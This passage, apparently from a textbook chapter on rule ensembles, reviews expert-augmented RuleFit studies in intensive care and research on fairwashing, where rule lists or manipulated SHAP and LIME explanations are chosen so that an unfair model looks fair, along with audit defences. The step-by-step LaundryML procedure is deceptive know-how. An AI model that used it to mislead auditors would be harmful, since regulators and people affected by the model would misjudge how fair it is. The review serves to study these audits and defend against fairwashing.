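Gennatas and colleagues used RuleFit to predict hospital deaths from the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2008. The model had 17 inputs, such as age, heart rate and coma score, and RuleFit kept 126 of about 2,000 candidate rules. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then saw all 126 rules in random order. For each rule, a web page showed the typical value and range of each input it uses, for the patients the rule covers and for all patients. Without seeing any death rates, the clinicians rated the covered patients' risk of death on a five-point scale from much lower to much higher than average. Rating all the rules took them 41 minutes on average.

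Gennatas and colleagues then ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate of the patients each rule covers. The difference between a rule's two ranks measures how much the clinicians' judgment disagrees with the data. Neither ranking uses RuleFit's coefficients or importance scores, which avoids the problem of overlapping rules. Unlike a coefficient, the death rate in a group of patients doesn't depend on which other rules the model contains. In the capital-gains model, for instance, the share of high earners among people with small gains would not have misled readers the way the positive coefficient for small gains did.

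The two rankings broadly agreed, but some rules' positions differed by more than 40 places. Gennatas and colleagues examined the 12 rules with the largest differences, the top 5% in each direction, and found several kinds of error.

The clinicians probably made some of the errors themselves. They overestimated the risk for patients aged about 74 and older whose other signs were good, and underestimated it for patients with high blood levels of urea or bilirubin, although earlier research had linked high levels of each to higher mortality.

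Another disagreement came from a coding error. One rule covered patients with the lowest coma scores, which normally mean a patient is barely responsive. The clinicians rated these patients as high-risk, but the patients' death rate was much lower than expected. Staff cannot assess the responsiveness of patients on a breathing tube, and the database listed all of them with the lowest score. In a later version of the data, 28% of patients with low scores and no tube died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube.

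The third problem involved the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a good sign, but patients covered by two rules with high ratios died more often than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. One rule's cut-off was 336.67, just above that average, so it covered only patients whose ratio had been measured. About 60% of those patients had a breathing tube. Of those with a tube, 13% died, compared with 4.6% of those without, which gives about 10% overall. The model was using the oxygen ratio as a proxy for breathing tubes, which were not among its inputs.

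Comparing input rankings would not have revealed this. The oxygen ratio was the most important input both in a random forest that predicted deaths and in one that predicted the clinicians' ratings, but for different reasons.

### Why disagreement is useful

The clinicians' judgements did not come from the database, so its coding errors could not affect them. When the judgements and the data disagree, the clinicians may be wrong, the data may be wrong, or the rule may be picking up a factor that isn't among its conditions. All three happened here, and each rule was specific enough for the researchers to find out which. The method doesn't need a reliable importance ranking, because the clinicians review every rule and a low-ranked rule can expose a coding error just as well as a high-ranked one. But the method can't expose an error that affects none of the selected rules.

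Gennatas and colleagues also used the disagreements to change the model. One version dropped the most disputed rules. Another penalised each rule's coefficient more heavily the more the clinicians disagreed with the data, and more heavily still if the clinicians agreed among themselves. Dropping rules lowered accuracy on held-out patients from the same database but raised it on two later data sets, one containing the same patients with many values recalculated and the other containing new patients from 2008 to 2012. Even on the later sets, dropping too many rules lowered accuracy, as happened when the model kept only the 53 least disputed rules.

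A model without the most disputed rules also needed less training data: its accuracy on the recalculated data levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set of rules. The difference in accuracy at the largest training size was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the test compared models trained on ten subsamples, so it shows that the gain was consistent, not that it was large. All the patients came from one hospital, and the advantage disappeared when the models were trained on the newer data as well.

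A later study found that dropping disputed rules slightly improved accuracy at a second hospital. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, predicted whether doctors would successfully remove a child's breathing tube 12 hours later. RuleFit selected 46 rules, and 25 clinicians rated them. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Dropping the three most disputed rules raised the AUC at the second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, a gain they consider unlikely to matter clinically. At the first hospital, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.817 to 0.814.

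The most disputed rule covered lightly sedated children who had been on the tube for only 12 hours. The model ranked their chance of success lowest of all 46 groups, while the clinicians ranked it 43rd, close to the highest. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the rule and assumed that doctors already considered these children ready. But the model's estimate was unreliable too. In the training data, none of these children had the tube removed successfully, compared with 20% in the first hospital's test data and 40% at the second hospital. Dropping this rule raised the AUC at the second hospital to 0.797, which was most of the total gain. The disagreement therefore helped identify an unreliable rule, even though the clinicians may have misread it.

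### Rule lists chosen to look fair

The clinicians in these studies saw every rule that RuleFit had selected. A company that wants to defend an unfair model can instead search for rules that make it look better, a practice that Aïvodji and colleagues named fairwashing in 2019. Their program, LaundryML, produces rule lists, which differ from rule ensembles in that the model checks the rules in order and only the first one that fires decides the prediction. It works as follows:

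1. Record the unfair model's decisions for the people who have asked for an explanation.
2. Search for the rule list that minimises (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length. Disagreement is the share of decisions that differ from the model's, and a higher β puts more weight on looking fair.
3. Forbid one of the conditions in that list and search again. Repeat with other conditions until there are 50 lists.
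4. Keep the lists that are at most half as unfair as the model and choose the one with the highest fidelity.

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a given prediction. The researchers tested the program on random forests trained to predict income from census records and reoffending from Florida criminal records:

| | Income, by gender | Reoffending, by race |
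|---|---|---|
| Gap in the forest's decisions | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap in the chosen list's decisions | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance rank of gender or race in the forest | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance rank in the list | last | 13th |

The income list is a close imitation, but the reoffending list gets one decision in four wrong, which an auditor should notice.

The program was more successful at explaining single decisions. For each of 2,634 women the income model had rejected, it searched for a list that gave her the same decision and treated men and women equally among people similar to her. At the highest setting of β, it found such a list for every woman.

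A surrogate that matches every one of the model's decisions has the same gap as the model, because the gap is calculated from the decisions. To reduce the gap by d, a list has to change a fraction of all decisions equal to at least d times the smaller group's share of people. If a third of the people are women, reducing the gap from 0.13 to 0.058 requires changing at least 0.072 × ⅓ = 2.4% of decisions. A list could therefore have a fidelity of up to 97.6% and still understate the gap by more than half. An auditor who has the model's decisions and knows who belongs to which group can calculate the true gap without a surrogate.

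*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the attack on four data sets and four types of model, using rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions as explanations. Logistic regressions with less than half the model's unfairness had fidelities above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. The credit result is less impressive than it looks, because the original models had gaps of only 0.02 to 0.03 between men and women.

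The explanations also worked for people who weren't included in the search, and even for other models. One explanation matched 95% of a neural network's decisions on income and between 93% and 95% of the decisions of three other models. An auditor therefore can't reliably detect fairwashing by checking whether fidelity drops on new people or after the company updates its model. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all explanations with similar fidelity. A wide range shows that fairwashing would be easy, but doesn't show whether anyone has done it.

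*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews another test, which compares a surrogate's fidelity between groups. A large difference is suspicious, although any imperfect surrogate will show some. A careful manipulator could also keep fidelity equal by changing the same share of decisions in each group, in women's favour and against men. Only the direction of the errors would then reveal the manipulation. The review concludes that fairwashing can't be ruled out in general.

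*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examine related attacks, in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME generate, so both tools rate the sensitive input as unimportant. In the test, a score called AXE, which uses only real data, always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. The test covered scores for single inputs, not rule lists, and a method that uses only real data cannot distinguish two inputs that always agree.

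Calculating the gap directly can also mislead if the company supplies the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes ways to alter an audit data set so that a model appears to meet a fairness standard, and statistical tests for detecting the changes.

### How omitted inputs affect trust

The bail explanations that Lakkaraju and Bastani built to mislead all had high fidelity. To find out what would persuade readers, they asked 47 law students which of 37 inputs a bail model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates.

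The model was itself a readable set of rules, so the researchers could measure how much people trusted it when they saw how it really worked. Forty-one of the students took part in this stage. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| Rules shown | Mention race and gender | Mention jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy |
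|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each version had only about ten people, so the percentages are imprecise (9.1% is one person in eleven), and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. But the difference between the versions with and without race and gender is too large to easily be chance, and the students' written reasons also focused on those two inputs. The students had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

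The students treated the absence of race from the explanation as evidence that the model did not use it. High fidelity can't support that conclusion when other inputs can stand in for race. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for explanations broken down by inputs of their choice, including race and gender, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well this works, but choosing the inputs lets readers look for one that the first explanation omitted.

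### Longer rules and several rules at once

People can also find a rule persuasive for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about rules in four subject areas. They found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the areas people somewhat preferred longer ones.

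Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description as more probable than a general one that includes it. "Older than 65 with kidney disease" can never apply to more patients than "older than 65", but the extra detail can make a rule sound better founded. RuleFit's rules may likewise seem more convincing because of the idle conditions they inherit from the trees.

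Finding a rule convincing is different from being able to apply it correctly. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when applying it to new cases, and plausible if they accept it as an explanation. An explanation's length can affect the two differently. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it harder to work out a model's output from longer explanations.

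Applying a rule ensemble is harder still when several rules fire. For the sample respondent in the depression model, a reader has to add four coefficients to the constant and convert the result into a probability. The clinicians in the intensive-care studies judged one rule at a time, and the law students judged whether to trust a model. Neither task shows whether people can combine rules correctly.

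One way to make rules easier to interpret is to design a system in which readers rarely need to consider several at once. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning system for intensive care that raises an alert as soon as any one of its 180 rules fires. On average, only about 1.1 rules fire per alert. The rules are long, with nearly nine conditions each, so the display summarises them as one of nine patterns, such as a rising heart rate with falling blood pressure. These summaries are easier to read than the rules, but a clinician who sees only a summary doesn't know the exact conditions that caused the alert. Experts helped to cut the list from 389 rules to 180 and revise those that remained. The F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.56, but the team also retuned the cut-offs, so the experts' judgement may not account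 for the whole gain.

### Deliberate selection and honest misreading

A list of rules can mislead even if nobody chose it to mislead. In all three equivalent versions of Fokkema and Strobl's small tree, exceeding 8 on x₁ raises the prediction by 4 or by 7, depending on x₂, and cases with x₁ above 8 have the highest prediction. But the rule "x₁ > 8" has a coefficient of 4 in one version and 7 in another, and does not appear in the third. Someone who reads the rules separately could therefore conclude that exceeding 8 adds 4, adds 7 or has no effect.

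Deliberate selection and misreading need different remedies. To guard against deliberate selection, an auditor can fit several surrogates independently, calculate group gaps from the model's own decisions and query the model directly. Fitting another honest ensemble does not prevent misreading, because its rules will overlap too. To avoid misreading, readers need to see the total prediction for a case and how it changes when one condition changes. Correct totals don't protect against fairwashing, however, because a fairwashed list also gives correct totals for its own rules.

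Someone can also mislead readers by quoting selectively from an honest list, for example by citing only the +2.76 rule from the capital-gains model.
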